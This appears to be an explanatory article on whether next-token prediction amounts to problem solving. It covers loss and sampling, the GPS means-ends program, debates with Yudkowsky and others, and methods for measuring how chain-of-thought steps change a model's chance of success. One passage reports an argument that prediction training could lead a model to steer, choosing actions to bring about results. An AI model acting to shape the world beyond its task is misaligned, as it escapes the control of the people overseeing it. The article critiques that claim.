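# Next-token prediction and problem solving: can a text predictor tell whether a change makes a solution more correct?

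## What a text predictor is and what solving a problem involves

Next-token prediction is the training method that gives large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar products, most of their knowledge. Developers show the model a stretch of text, have it assign a probability to everything that might come next, and adjust it to give a higher probability to what actually came next. Solving a problem means getting from a question to a correct answer, a working program or a valid proof, usually by changing an attempt and keeping the changes that help. Researchers disagree about how far training in prediction alone produces this ability. Text is full of mistakes, and a common mistake is a likely continuation. But predicting a mathematics textbook well requires getting much of the mathematics right.

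### Tokens, probabilities and the training loss

A token is a word or a piece of a word. According to Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, a word is usually about one to three tokens. A language model takes a sequence of tokens, called the context, and gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, work through the context "So long and thanks for" with a vocabulary cut down to four words. The network first computes a raw score for each word: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". A function named softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results:

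p(w) = exp(score of w) / Σ exp(score of v), summing over every word v in the vocabulary.

The probabilities come out at 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

Training uses a measure of error called the loss. At a single position in the text, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In this example, the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, if the next token is "all", and about 2.53 if it is "that". The training procedure averages the loss over many positions and adjusts the network's weights to lower that average. At each position the model receives the true preceding tokens rather than its own earlier guesses, which is called teacher forcing. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer at each position is the next token in the text.

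The loss contains no term for truth. It scores a broken proof in a forum post the same way as a sound proof in a textbook, token by token, and when a passage contains an error, a model gets a lower loss by giving that error a high probability. Training favors correct statements only to the extent that people write them, though that extent is considerable. For example, Jurafsky and Martin list "The square root of 4 is 2" among the sentences from which a model might learn.

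A base model is a model that has had this training and nothing further.

### How a predictor writes

To produce text, a program runs the model on the context, picks one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer context. In the textbook's example, the program might first pick "all", after which "the" has a probability of 0.77. The loop ends when the program picks a special token that marks the end of the text.

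A setting called temperature controls how often the program draws less probable words. The program divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95. At 10, the four words have nearly equal probabilities, between 0.23 and 0.27. A model's answer is therefore one draw from a distribution, so the same model can be right on one run and wrong on the next. Lowering the temperature makes the most probable answer come up more often, which helps only when that answer is correct.

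### A puzzle with a likely wrong answer

If a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, then the ball costs five cents. *Decoding Stumpers* (2023) gives the algebra. If the ball costs x dollars, then x + (x + 1) = 1.10, so x = 0.05. Ten cents is the answer that comes to mind at once, but it is wrong because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

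The original puzzle is so famous that its solution may appear many times in a model's training data. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) therefore used 150 new puzzles, 50 with the same pattern and 50 with each of two other patterns that also tempt people into a quick wrong answer. GPT-3-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time, gave the tempting answer to 80% of them and the correct answer to 5%. Human participants gave the tempting answer 55% of the time and the correct answer 38% of the time.

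That OpenAI model had already had some training beyond prediction, but base models also give tempting answers. In *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, a companion study with its own scoring, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) found such answers in 63% of LLaMA's responses and 56% of BLOOM's, on a set that added trick questions to the puzzles. When they removed the phrase "more than" from the bat-and-ball type, GPT-3-davinci-003 answered every one correctly. They interpret this to mean that the phrase makes the result of a simple subtraction the most probable continuation. The altered question is also easier, so the test does not completely isolate the effect of the wording, but it does rule out a plain inability to do arithmetic.

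The probability a text predictor assigns to an answer depends on the context. When Hagendorff and colleagues put 30 solved examples before a new bat-and-ball puzzle, a model's accuracy rose from 0% to about 78% with no change to its weights. Better models can also make fewer of these errors. ChatGPT-4 answered 96% of the 150 puzzles correctly. The risk that a text predictor will repeat a wrong answer common in human writing therefore depends on the model and on the text before the question.

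### Chain of thought, and what has happened to a 2026 model

Most of ChatGPT-4's correct answers came with a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. The model produces each token in a single pass through the network, but each pass reads everything written so far, so the model can use its earlier steps to work out later ones. For example, "0.05" is much more likely to follow the equation "x + (x + 1) = 1.10" than the question alone.

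A model can write out its steps and still get them wrong. Hagendorff and colleagues added "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" to each puzzle, and GPT-3-davinci-003's tempting but wrong answers fell from 80% to 29%. Its correct answers rose only from 5% to 28%, because it now made mistakes in the algebra instead, and other kinds of error rose from 15% to 43%. ChatGPT-4 did not depend much on written steps. When the researchers forbade it to show any working, its share of correct answers fell from 95% to 88%.

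Training for models sold in 2026 goes well beyond prediction. Jurafsky and Martin describe two later stages, in which developers train the model first on instructions paired with good responses and then on people's preferences between responses. Developers of reasoning models add reinforcement learning, in which the model makes complete attempts and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the company's reasoning models are trained this way to produce a long chain of thought before answering, and that they learn to "try different strategies, and recognize their mistakes". Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and lists prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning as part of the corpus.

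"Trained only to predict text" therefore describes a stage in making these systems, not the product people use. A success by Astra or Opus 5 is weak evidence about what prediction alone can do, since later training may have supplied the ability. The products may also lack weaknesses found in the base models they are built on.

### The operations of problem solving

The following Python function should add up a list of prices. It has a fault in the loop.

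```python
def total(prices):
    s = 0
    for i in range(len(prices) - 1):
        s = s + prices[i]
    return s
```

Python numbers the items of a list from 0, and `range(n)` runs from 0 to n − 1. With three prices the loop visits positions 0 and 1 and never reaches the last one. For the list 3, 4, 5 the function returns 7, and the right total is 12. The faulty function is a candidate solution, meaning a complete or partial attempt at the problem. Someone repairing it might go through these versions of the loop:

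| Loop | Result for 3, 4, 5 | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| `range(len(prices) - 1)` | 7 | starting point |
| `range(1, len(prices))` | 9 | undo |
| `range(len(prices) + 1)` | error: there is no fourth price | undo |
| `range(len(prices))` | 12 | keep |

Four operations are at work here.

*Proposing a change* means coming up with a different line to try. In a proof or a calculation, the change is more often an added step than an edit. Text prediction is good for this because a model trained on a lot of code will put most of its probability on loops that at least look reasonable. But the faulty line also looks reasonable, because `range(len(prices) - 1)` is correct in a loop that compares each price with the next.

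*Predicting or observing the effect* means finding out what the change does to the candidate. The repairer can observe the effect by running the function, or predict it by tracing the loop on paper to see which positions it visits. Running the function is dependable, but it requires a computer and a test, which prediction does not. With an unfinished proof, there may be nothing to run.

*Keeping or undoing the change* requires a standard for comparing the two versions, and a poor standard can lead to the wrong choice. The version that starts at position 1 returns 9, which is closer to the correct total of 12 than the original's 7, so someone judging by closeness would keep it. But on the list 5, 4, 3, the original returns 9 and the altered version returns 7. The altered version only omits the first price instead of the last.

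*Deciding when to stop* means judging whether the candidate is good enough. A result of 12 on one list is encouraging but doesn't prove that the function is correct. The original faulty function also returns the right total, 0, for an empty list, so a repairer who tested only that case would have stopped before finding the fault.

The sampling loop of a language model supplies some of this directly. Each draw proposes an addition to the text, and the process stops at an end marker, which is drawn because the text is likely to end there, whether or not the problem is solved. The loop has no separate step for evaluating an addition and no way to delete one. A model can still in effect undo a step by writing "that is wrong" in its chain of thought and starting again, provided that it writes this when the step really is wrong. Any evaluation has to come from the network's computation, the text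 it has written, or a tool outside the model. The argument over text predictors is largely about whether prediction alone can produce this evaluation.

### What "amounting to" a problem solver could mean

People who ask whether a predictor amounts to a problem solver often have different standards in mind.

By one standard, based only on behaviour, a system that produces correct solutions is solving problems, whatever happens inside it. Rothschild traces this standard to Descartes, who held in 1637 that no machine could give a meaningful answer to whatever people said to it, and to Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 replacing the question of whether machines think with a test of conversation. Rothschild argues that language models pass a modest version of the test, because they draw reasonable inferences across many subjects and do more than recite. In his view, a model can answer without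 solving the problem only when the prompt and the answer appear together in its training data as one sequence. Famous puzzles and their answers do appear together in this way.

A stricter standard requires the model to evaluate possible continuations. The network, or the text it writes, must represent whether one continuation would leave the solution better than another, and this must influence what the model writes next. Correct output cannot establish that this happens. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) cites Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who in 1972 treated producing right answers as only a first step towards explaining intelligent behaviour. A chain of thought in which two options are compared and one is rejected is better evidence, but not conclusive, because phrases of doubt and correction are common in human writing and a model can reproduce them as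 likely text.

The remaining standard is reliable performance on new problems. Fascendini and colleagues tested it with 30 well-known riddles and an altered version of each. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, and the solution is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is no trick. Nine models averaged 84.9% on the original riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones, while people scored 50.5% and 80.5%. The better a model could recite a riddle from its opening words, the more often it got that riddle right and the more often it got the altered version wrong. These results are for quick answers, since none of the models used an extended reasoning mode and the prompt asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. Results also varied between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell the least, and it recognised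 most of the altered versions as plain questions.

*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports a similar drop on logic puzzles. Eleven models were almost perfect on 25 familiar puzzles but well below human performance on 149 variations. A case in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) suggests that longer reasoning does not always fix this. It used Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle, changed so that the rabbits were permanently infertile. A model without reasoning training answered that the population stays the same. A reasoning model dismissed that reading as trivial, assumed the infertility was temporary and calculated the usual Fibonacci growth.

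In contrast to these failures, OpenAI claims in its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement that the model has helped to settle long-standing open questions in mathematics, which it could not do by recitation alone. However, Astra was also trained with reinforcement learning, so the claim is about the finished model and doesn't show what training on next-token prediction achieves by itself.

Which standard to apply depends on what the answer is for. A company that wants a model to repair its programs only needs it to work reliably on code it has not seen, however it produces the repairs. Someone who claims that prediction by itself gives rise to evaluation has to show, in a base model, the process of evaluation as well as the score.

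## The argument that a solver must know whether a change helps

The main argument against text prediction as a way of solving problems is about evaluation. It grants that a model can propose reasonable-looking changes, but denies that training in prediction teaches it which changes are improvements. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. A hard problem has far too many candidate solutions for anyone to find a correct one by guessing.
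2. Only information about whether a change helps makes that number manageable.
3. Next-token prediction rewards a model for matching existing text, whether or not the text is correct.
4. Therefore, prediction alone does not supply the information a solver needs.

The first two premises come from research on problem solving in the 1950s, and the third comes from the debate over language models.

### A lock with four dials

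A combination lock is an old illustration of the first two premises. Suppose it has four dials numbered 0 to 9, which makes 10,000 settings, and it opens only when all four are right. Someone who starts at a random setting and never repeats one may have to try all 9,999 others, and will need about 5,000 tries on average. Getting three dials right doesn't help, because the lock feels the same as it does with none right.

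Now suppose the lock is worn and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct digit. The person turns the first dial until it clicks, leaves it there and moves to the next. Each dial has nine other digits, so opening the lock takes at most 4 × 9 = 36 changes, and 18 on average. A lock with *n* dials of *k* digits has *kⁿ* settings but takes at most *n*(*k* − 1) changes to open, so eight ten-digit dials would take at most 72 changes, despite having 100 million settings.

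Less precise information also helps a lot. If the lock clicked only when a pair of dials was right, opening it would take at most 2 × 99 = 198 changes. But this limit depends on the clicks never being wrong and on a correct dial staying correct whatever happens to the others. Most problems don't have both properties. In the faulty Python function described earlier, one change brought the total closer to the right answer but did not repair the loop.

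### Means-ends analysis

The first premise goes back to the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon. The original account is Newell and Simon's *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958), and *Computers and Automation* (1959) printed a later conference version by all three men. They described a problem as a set of objects and a set of operators that turn one object into another. In a proof, the objects are theorems and the operators are rules of inference. In programming, the objects are the possible contents of the computer's memory and the operators are instructions. They noted that the amount of exploration needed to solve a problem generally grows exponentially with the number of steps in its solution.

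GPS dealt with this growth through means-ends analysis. The program compared its current state with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked for an operator that affects that kind of difference. If it could not yet apply the operator, it set a new goal of making the operator usable. The everyday example in *Computers and Automation* is a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference is distance, and a car changes distance. The car needs a battery, a repair shop has batteries, and he can telephone the shop to say he needs one.

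In one demonstration, GPS had to turn the logical expression "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R":

| Expression | Difference from the target | Rule applied |
|---|---|---|
| R and (not-P implies Q) | R is on the wrong side | swap the two sides |
| (not-P implies Q) and R | "implies" in place of "or" | rewrite "A implies B" as "not-A or B" |
| (P or Q) and R | P and Q are in the wrong order | swap the two |
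| (Q or P) and R | none | stop |

At the second row, GPS first evaluated a different rule. Using it would have required changing "implies" to "or" beforehand, which was the difference the program was already working to remove. GPS rejected that goal because it was no easier than the one it already had.

GPS could do this because its designers had given it a table showing which rules affect which differences, and a list, which they called "criteria of progress", ranking the differences by importance. The information about whether a change helped therefore came from people, and using it required a target expression for comparison, which a programmer writing new code does not have. The method was also fallible because, as the designers said, means-ends analysis looks only one step ahead. They therefore added a planning method that solves a simplified version of the problem first. In their example,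 the first plan it produced failed when GPS applied it to the full problem.

Newell, Shaw and Simon concluded that their methods produce many more possibilities than a program can explore, and that evaluation strongly affects what GPS can solve. They described problem solving as a "battle of selection techniques against a space of possibilities" that grows exponentially.

GPS shows that information about progress can make a large search space manageable. The second premise, that *only* such information can do this, is too strong. A pupil who knows long multiplication can find a product without trying any candidates, and someone who has solved a similar problem can begin with the method that worked. Experience also narrows the space, and a model trained on trillions of words has learned many methods. The premise is more plausible for problems that no familiar method fits, but how many problems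 are like that for a given model is an empirical question.

### Sampling and search

Much of the modern form of the argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI. He describes certain hard problems as searches for an input whose result gets a high score, and has written that it would be very new and exciting to learn that they were not. A commenter in an online discussion attributes to him the further view that many or all of the problems worthy of a superintelligence require search and evaluation, and that sampling from a distribution will not solve them. The commenter thinks that GPT-4 does no search when it writes and only samples from a distribution fixed in advance, but adds that the sampling process might contain a hidden search and evaluation process.

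Even if nothing is hidden, sampling can find a correct solution in few attempts when the distribution favors correct steps. Suppose a solution has *n* steps and a model picks each one correctly with probability *p*, independently. A complete attempt is then correct with probability *pⁿ*. For someone guessing blindly at the four-dial lock, *p* is 0.1 and the chance is 1 in 10,000. Without hearing a click, a model that gave each correct digit a probability of 0.5 would open the lock after 16 attempts on average.

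Longer solutions are much harder to get right. With 200 steps and *p* = 0.9, a fully correct solution would take about 1.4 billion attempts on average. With *p* = 0.99, it would take between seven and eight. These figures are only illustrative, because real steps are not independent and a solver can often recover from a poor one. But they show that the first premise, that there are too many candidates to guess, depends on the solver. Researchers can test it for a particular model by drawing many samples and counting the correct ones. There must still be a way to recognise a correct sample, just as the lock opening shows that a guess is right.

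Some people in this debate argue that sampling and search are close to being the same thing. Their argument uses a short piece of mathematics. Let *M*(*x*) be the probability that the predictor gives to a candidate *x*, and let *u*(*x*) be a score for that candidate. Now look for the distribution Π that has the highest average score without moving too far from *M*:

maximise E[*u*(*x*)] − KL(Π ‖ *M*)

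Here E is the average over candidates drawn from Π, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. The solution is

Π(*x*) = *M*(*x*) · exp(*u*(*x*)) / *Z*,

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. So sampling from a suitably adjusted predictor is the solution to an optimisation problem.

Suppose a model gives a faulty loop a probability of 0.6, the correct loop 0.3 and another faulty loop 0.1. If the correct loop scores 2 and the others score 0, its weight becomes 0.3 × e², or about 2.22, and its probability rises to 0.76. A higher score would bring that probability closer to 1. But someone or something has to know which loop is correct to assign the scores. The mathematics shows how to combine a predictor with an evaluation, but not whether the predictor already contains one.

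The equivalence also holds only for whole distributions, not for picking a single best candidate. One participant in the discussion gave the example of an essay praising a company. Drawing five essays from GPT-3 and keeping the one that a sentiment classifier rates most positive should give a sensible essay. Scoring every possible string of 600 tokens and taking the best would, the participant expected, give something like the word "good" repeated 600 times. If that is right, searching every string with a flawed score can do worse than choosing among a few likely ones, because the predictor keeps the candidates sensible and the classifier cannot.

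### What finished text leaves out

Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, supports the third premise in *Process vs. Product*, written when GPT-4 was OpenAI's most advanced model. He argues that models are trained on finished work and not on the process that produced it. The training text includes the Sherlock Holmes stories but nothing about how Arthur Conan Doyle devised the plots, and it includes working code but not the debugging. A person writing a textbook may stop in the middle of a chapter to revise the outline, but the finished book doesn't show this.

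Newman also points out that the loss gives every word equal weight, so a model is trained as much to match a writer's style as to get facts right. He cites a Microsoft researcher's remark that reasoning comes up only once every twenty or thirty words. This somewhat overstates the imbalance, because the loss is larger at words the model predicts poorly, which may include those that require reasoning.

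A model can also produce the wording of a check without doing a valid check. *GPT-4 Doesn't Figure Things Out, It Already Knows Them* describes a test in which GPT-4 was asked to choose three numbers that form a prime when written side by side. It chose 2, 3 and 7, declared 237 prime and began to give a reason, although 237 is 3 × 79.

Newman's own counterexample is a tool that Google trained on the sequence of edits its programmers made. Starting from an empty file, the tool wrote a working skeleton, then added functions one at a time, revising earlier parts where necessary. It learned this by prediction, so Newman's complaint is about the text, not the training method. The edits were still an incomplete record because they did not show programmers thinking, reading or running the program. Ordinary web text also contains some records of process, such as worked solutions and forum threads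 about tracking down bugs. How much of this a corpus contains and how much a model learns from it are empirical questions.

Newman listed three ways he might be wrong: models might learn from far fewer examples, as people do; they might become able to talk themselves through a complex task step by step; or they might see so many finished works that they could produce new ones directly. He was "fairly skeptical" of the step-by-step approach and thought it would still need training on particular tasks. Reasoning models now work this way, but they are trained with reinforcement learning as well as prediction. Their success is evidence against his doubts about language models in general, but much weaker evidence against the claim that prediction on finished text is insufficient.

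### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

Yudkowsky also made one of the best-known arguments *for* the power of prediction. His 2023 post *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* imagines a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors, such as "8633, 89, 97". The person who wrote that line chose 89 and 97 and multiplied them. A model reading from left to right has to predict 89 from 8633, so unless it has memorised the line, it has to factor the number. Factoring is harder than multiplying, which is all the writer did and all that checking the answer requires. Yudkowsky does not expect GPT models to manage this for large primes, but he argues that a predictor may need more ability than the person who wrote the text.

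He also gives the example of a scientific paper's results section, which reports what happened in an experiment and which its authors may not have been able to foresee. Many texts took their authors hours to write, while a model has only a fixed number of computing steps for each token. To predict that a particular person will make a particular mistake, a model may need to know that person very well, and it need not be prone to the mistake itself. So a model that gives a high probability to "ten cents" in the bat-and-ball puzzle may have worked out that the correct answer is five cents.

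Limited model size is another reason to expect a text predictor to learn skills rather than memorize answers. A network cannot store every sum on the internet, but if it learns to add, it can predict what follows "45324 + 58272 =" and similar strings.

These examples limit what the third premise can show. Where the text is reliably correct, a predictor can match it only by giving correct answers itself.

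Someone replying to the post agreed that the prediction task is not capped at human ability, but objected that this reveals little about what a model will learn. Many people want to predict winning lottery numbers, for example, but cannot. A model has limited capacity, and training uses it where it lowers the loss most for the capacity used. The way to predict a common human error that takes the least capacity may be to copy the process that causes it, which would give the model the same error. Yudkowsky answered that he had only meant to refute the idea that a system trained on human text cannot become more capable than the people who wrote it. The critic agreed that this idea is wrong.

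Another commenter described a case in which predicting each token well produces a bad whole. A hash function turns a text into a string of characters that looks random. Calculating the string from the text is easy, but recovering the text from the string is practically impossible. The commenter's example is a page that gives the string first and the text second. A program would write such a page by choosing a text, calculating its string, and then printing the string followed by the text.

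Training on prediction discourages that strategy. Suppose each character in the string is equally likely to be any of 64 characters. A model that spreads its probability evenly has a loss of −ln(1/64), about 4.16, per character. If it instead chose a text and put 99% of its probability on the characters that text implies, it would almost always be wrong, and its average loss would be about 8.6 per character. Training therefore pushes the model towards even probabilities. When the model generates a page, it prints a random string followed by an unrelated text.

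A third participant replied that even tiny improvements in guessing the text would lower the loss in principle, and that a model might apply a strategy learned from texts that are easier to guess. The hash example is also deliberately extreme, but many ordinary solutions require the writer to settle a later part before an earlier one. A proof may open by defining a quantity whose purpose becomes clear only at the end. To write such an opening for a new theorem, a model must first work out something about the rest of the proof.

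### From the training task to the trained system

The premises do not establish step 4, the conclusion that prediction alone does not supply information about which changes help. Under the premises, training gives no direct reward for evaluating changes, but a system can acquire abilities that its training does not directly reward.

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that next-token prediction is the process that shaped a language model, and that the model can compute something quite different when it answers a question. He compares this to evolution, which shaped the human brain for survival and reproduction, although a person doing a mathematics problem is not thinking about either. He adds that, according to one influential theory in neuroscience, the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input. On this theory, a child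 learns to add partly because addition helps the child predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". He also cites work at Anthropic on how Claude predicts line breaks, which found that the model tracks its position in the line with an elaborate geometric representation that nobody designed.

Alexander's argument shows that training a model to predict text does not rule out its being able to evaluate changes to a solution, but it does not show that any model does so. Evolution failed to give people many abilities that would have helped them, and keeping count of the characters in a line is very different from judging a step in a proof.

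*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a stronger claim. It gives the example of a transcript in which a student asks a physics professor a question and the professor thinks in silence before answering. According to the supplement, a model that could predict a novel answer the first time it appeared would have to reason about physics at least as well as the professor. The supplement then argues that training for prediction alone would probably lead to steering, which means choosing actions to bring about a result. A predictor of a complicated world would need internal parts that direct its attention to whatever matters most for the prediction. It might also predict better by acting on the world, as a scientist does by running an experiment.

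The point about the professor holds only if a model predicts that well, and critics of text prediction doubt that a model trained this way ever would. Directing attention is a form of selection, which makes some internal evaluation more plausible, but it selects information rather than a better solution. The comparison with experiments fits base models poorly because their training text is already written, so their predictions can't change what comes next. The supplement itself notes that reinforcement learning now adds steering directly.

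It takes experiments to find out whether a base model can tell which changes help, and the answer may differ between models and kinds of problem. If a model can, its probabilities or internal activity should distinguish a helpful change from a harmful one even when both look equally ordinary as text. A good test would use pairs such as `range(len(prices))` and `range(len(prices) - 1)`, where the right choice depends on the task.

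## Defining and measuring the effect of a change on correctness

To test whether a model can identify helpful changes, researchers need a separate measure of how much each change helped. The right measure depends on whether the solution is finished. Researchers can run a finished program before and after an edit and compare the results. A half-written proof has no result yet, so they instead need to compare how likely it is to end up correct before and after the change.

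### Finished candidates

For a finished candidate, the effect of a change is

score after the change − score before the change.

The score can be 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one, or it can be the share of tests that the candidate passes. Take the faulty Python function from earlier, which should add up a list of prices, and test it on the lists 3, 4, 5 and 5, 4, 3 and on an empty list. The original gets only the empty list right, so it scores 1/3. The three edits to its loop have these effects:

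| Loop after the edit | Tests passed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `range(1, len(prices))` | 1 of 3 | 0 |
| `range(len(prices) + 1)` | 0 of 3 | −1/3 |
| `range(len(prices))` | 3 of 3 | +2/3 |

An all-or-nothing score would not change after the edit that makes the function crash, because the function was already wrong. It also would not rise if an edit repaired one of two faults. A test-based score can rise after such a repair, but only if some test fails because of that fault alone.

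### Partial candidates

For a partial candidate, the effect of a change is the difference it makes to the chance of success. Let V(*s*) be the probability that work continued from a partial solution *s* ends in a correct answer. The effect of adding a step *a* is then

V(*s* with *a* added) − V(*s*).

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle et al., 2026) applies this definition to the steps of a chain of thought and calls the difference the step's "advantage", a term from reinforcement learning.

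V depends on who or what continues the work and on how much more work they may do. A sliding-tile puzzle shows this, and also why V differs from a score. The puzzle has eight numbered tiles and one gap in a 3 × 3 frame. A move slides a neighbouring tile into the gap, and the goal is to put the numbers in order with the gap at the bottom right.

```
Start      8 slid right    6 slid down
1 2 3      1 2 3           1 2 3
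5 7 6      5 7 6           5 7 _
4 8 _      4 _ 8           4 8 6
```

At the start, five tiles (1, 2, 3, 6 and 8) are in their places. Only two moves are possible, and each moves a correctly placed tile out of place, lowering the score from five to four. But sliding 8 right is the better move, because the puzzle can then be solved in five more moves (7 down, 5 right, 4 up, 7 left, 8 left). After 6 slides down, the shortest solution takes seven.

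The table gives V for three continuers. Where there is a limit of six moves, the move under evaluation counts as one of them.

| Who continues | V at the start | V after 8 slides right | V after 6 slides down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone moving at random, six moves | 1/432 | 1/216 | 0 |
| A perfect solver, six moves | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A perfect solver, no limit | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Sliding the 8 lowers the present score and doubles the random mover's chance of success. Sliding it straight back would raise the score again but reduce the chance to zero, because the four remaining moves are too few to solve the puzzle. A more correct position is therefore not always closer to being solved, and a solver that kept only changes that raised the score would never leave the starting position.

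In the random mover's row, the mover picks each of the two moves half the time, and the average of 1/216 and 0 is 1/432, the value at the start. In general, when the continuer itself proposes the next step, the average effect of that step is zero, because V is already an average over every step the continuer might choose. A language model that adds steps from its own distribution will sometimes raise its chance of success and sometimes lower it, but it can only improve on its starting chance on average by favoring the steps that raise it.

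### Choosing the continuer

For the perfect solver with no limit, no move has any effect. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, describe the same difficulty with language models. A very capable model can finish a problem from almost anywhere and a very weak one fails from almost anywhere, so with either model, a step that only restates the question looks as good as a real advance. They therefore measure the effects of steps with a separate model, called the prover, and use those effects to train a model that scores steps. They found that a prover can be useful even when it is weaker than the model whose steps it measures.

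Setlur and colleagues also give an example that shows why the effect of a step matters as well as V. One step from a promising partial solution lowers the chance of success by 0.05, and another step from a less promising one raises it by 0.20. A search that keeps only the partial solutions with the highest V keeps the harmful step and discards the helpful one.

A step can have zero effect on correctness even when the answer depends on it. Du and colleagues give the example of a model working out a long logical expression. If the model would reach the right answer from any point in its reasoning, then a step that evaluates one part of the expression has an effect of zero, because the model would have done that work anyway.

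A weaker model can be the better continuer, as Li and Goyal (2025) found in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*. They took maths problems that all 15 of their models could solve reliably, cut each model's reasoning short, and inserted a passage of the same model's reasoning about a different question. AM-Thinking-32B, the best of the 15 at maths, then reached the correct answer only 33.4% of the time. Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model with a far lower maths score, did so 98.4% of the time. A figure for V therefore means little without the name of the continuer.

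### Estimating the chance of success

Calculating V exactly for a language model requires adding up the probabilities of an enormous number of possible continuations. Researchers instead estimate V by having the model continue from the same point many times and counting how often it reaches the known answer.

Suppose 30 of 100 continuations succeed before a step and 45 of 100 succeed after it. The estimated effect is 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15. Its standard error, a measure of how far chance is likely to move the estimate, is

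√(0.30 × 0.70 / 100 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 100) ≈ 0.07.

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.28, so the step probably helped, but the effect could be small or large. Halving the standard error takes four times as many continuations. A researcher would need about 4,300 continuations from each of the two points to measure an effect of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01.

Many studies use far fewer continuations. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) uses between 4 and 16 at each point. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) began with 4 and warns that if the true chance of success is 0.5, at least 3 of 4 continuations will succeed 31% of the time. After extending 148 unclear cases to 8 continuations, it found at most 2 successes in 55 cases and at least 6 in 38. The other 55 had 3 to 5 successes and remained unclear.

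If a researcher tests each step of a 200-step chain of thought separately at the usual 5% significance level, about ten steps will appear to matter even if none does. Du and colleagues therefore look for points where the estimates shift and stay shifted. They count a step as consequential only if there is at least a 95% probability that it changed V by more than 0.1.

Estimating V at 20 points along a 10,000-token chain, with 128 continuations at each point, requires generating nearly 13 million tokens. The method also requires a known answer, so a model cannot use it on an unsolved problem. Researchers use it to find out what a good predictor should have output.

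The length allowed for each continuation can distort the results. Bulut gave each one 1,024 tokens of reasoning. As a chain gets longer, less work remains, and at some point the rest fits within the limit. The success rate then jumps even if the latest step was routine. To correct for this, he compared each partial chain with new attempts that had the same total number of tokens. Out of 178 combinations of problem and model, he found one in which the partial chain had a large advantage that new attempts could not match. One in 178 overstates how rare this is, because 84 of the combinations were never solved and 43 were solved almost from the start. In all nine cases that allowed an exact comparison, continuing the chain still beat starting again, mostly because it saved work that a longer new attempt could have done.

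### How the chance of success moves along a chain of thought

The most detailed measurements come from Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues at Apple (2026). In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, they estimated V, which they call "potential", from 128 continuations at each point. They avoided the length problem by limiting each partial chain and its continuation to a combined 32,000 tokens. Most of their results are on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, but they also used easier maths problems, science questions and programming tasks. They tested four ordinary models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and two reasoning models from the Qwen3 family.

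For each model, they kept chains that ended in the correct answer, on problems that the model did not always solve. They divided each chain into 20 pieces and looked for four patterns:

- a steady path, where no piece lowers V by more than 10 percentage points;
- a sharp rise, where one piece raises V by at least 40 points;
- a large drop, where V falls by at least 30 points, possibly over several pieces;
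- a late rise, where V is still below 5% just before the end.

The percentages below are shares of correct chains on the 2024 AIME problems.

| Model | Steady path | Sharp rise | Large drop | Late rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 40% | 5% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 62% | 9.5% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 15% | 46% | 33% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 17% | 37% | 40% | 5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (reasoning) | 15% | 55% | 41% | 10% |
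| Qwen3-32B (reasoning) | 36% | 36% | 18% | 0% |

Even among chains that ended correctly, fewer than half followed a steady path. Sampling error explains part of the unsteadiness. With 128 continuations, a chain whose true V stayed at 0.5 throughout would show on average about one drop of more than 10 points by chance. It would almost never show a rise of 40 points, so the sharp rises are real. Bachmann and colleagues conclude that reasoning models have more large drops than ordinary ones, but their figures are mixed, because both Llama models had more large drops than Qwen3-32B. Paths were steadier on programming tasks, where Qwen2.5-7B followed a steady path 73% of the time.

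Individual chains show what causes these movements. In a geometry problem, Qwen2.5-7B first tried a standard inequality that was too weak, and V fell sharply. V rose again when the model noticed a symmetry and when it found the root of a cubic equation. The last rise came from a simple piece of arithmetic that the model often got wrong. In another problem, solving a system of equations for one unknown barely changed V, while substituting the result to get the other raised it a lot, which is the reverse of what a person would expect. In a third problem, V stayed flat through a long stretch of reasoning that looked relevant, and then the model guessed the right answer, which gets full credit if only the final answer is checked.

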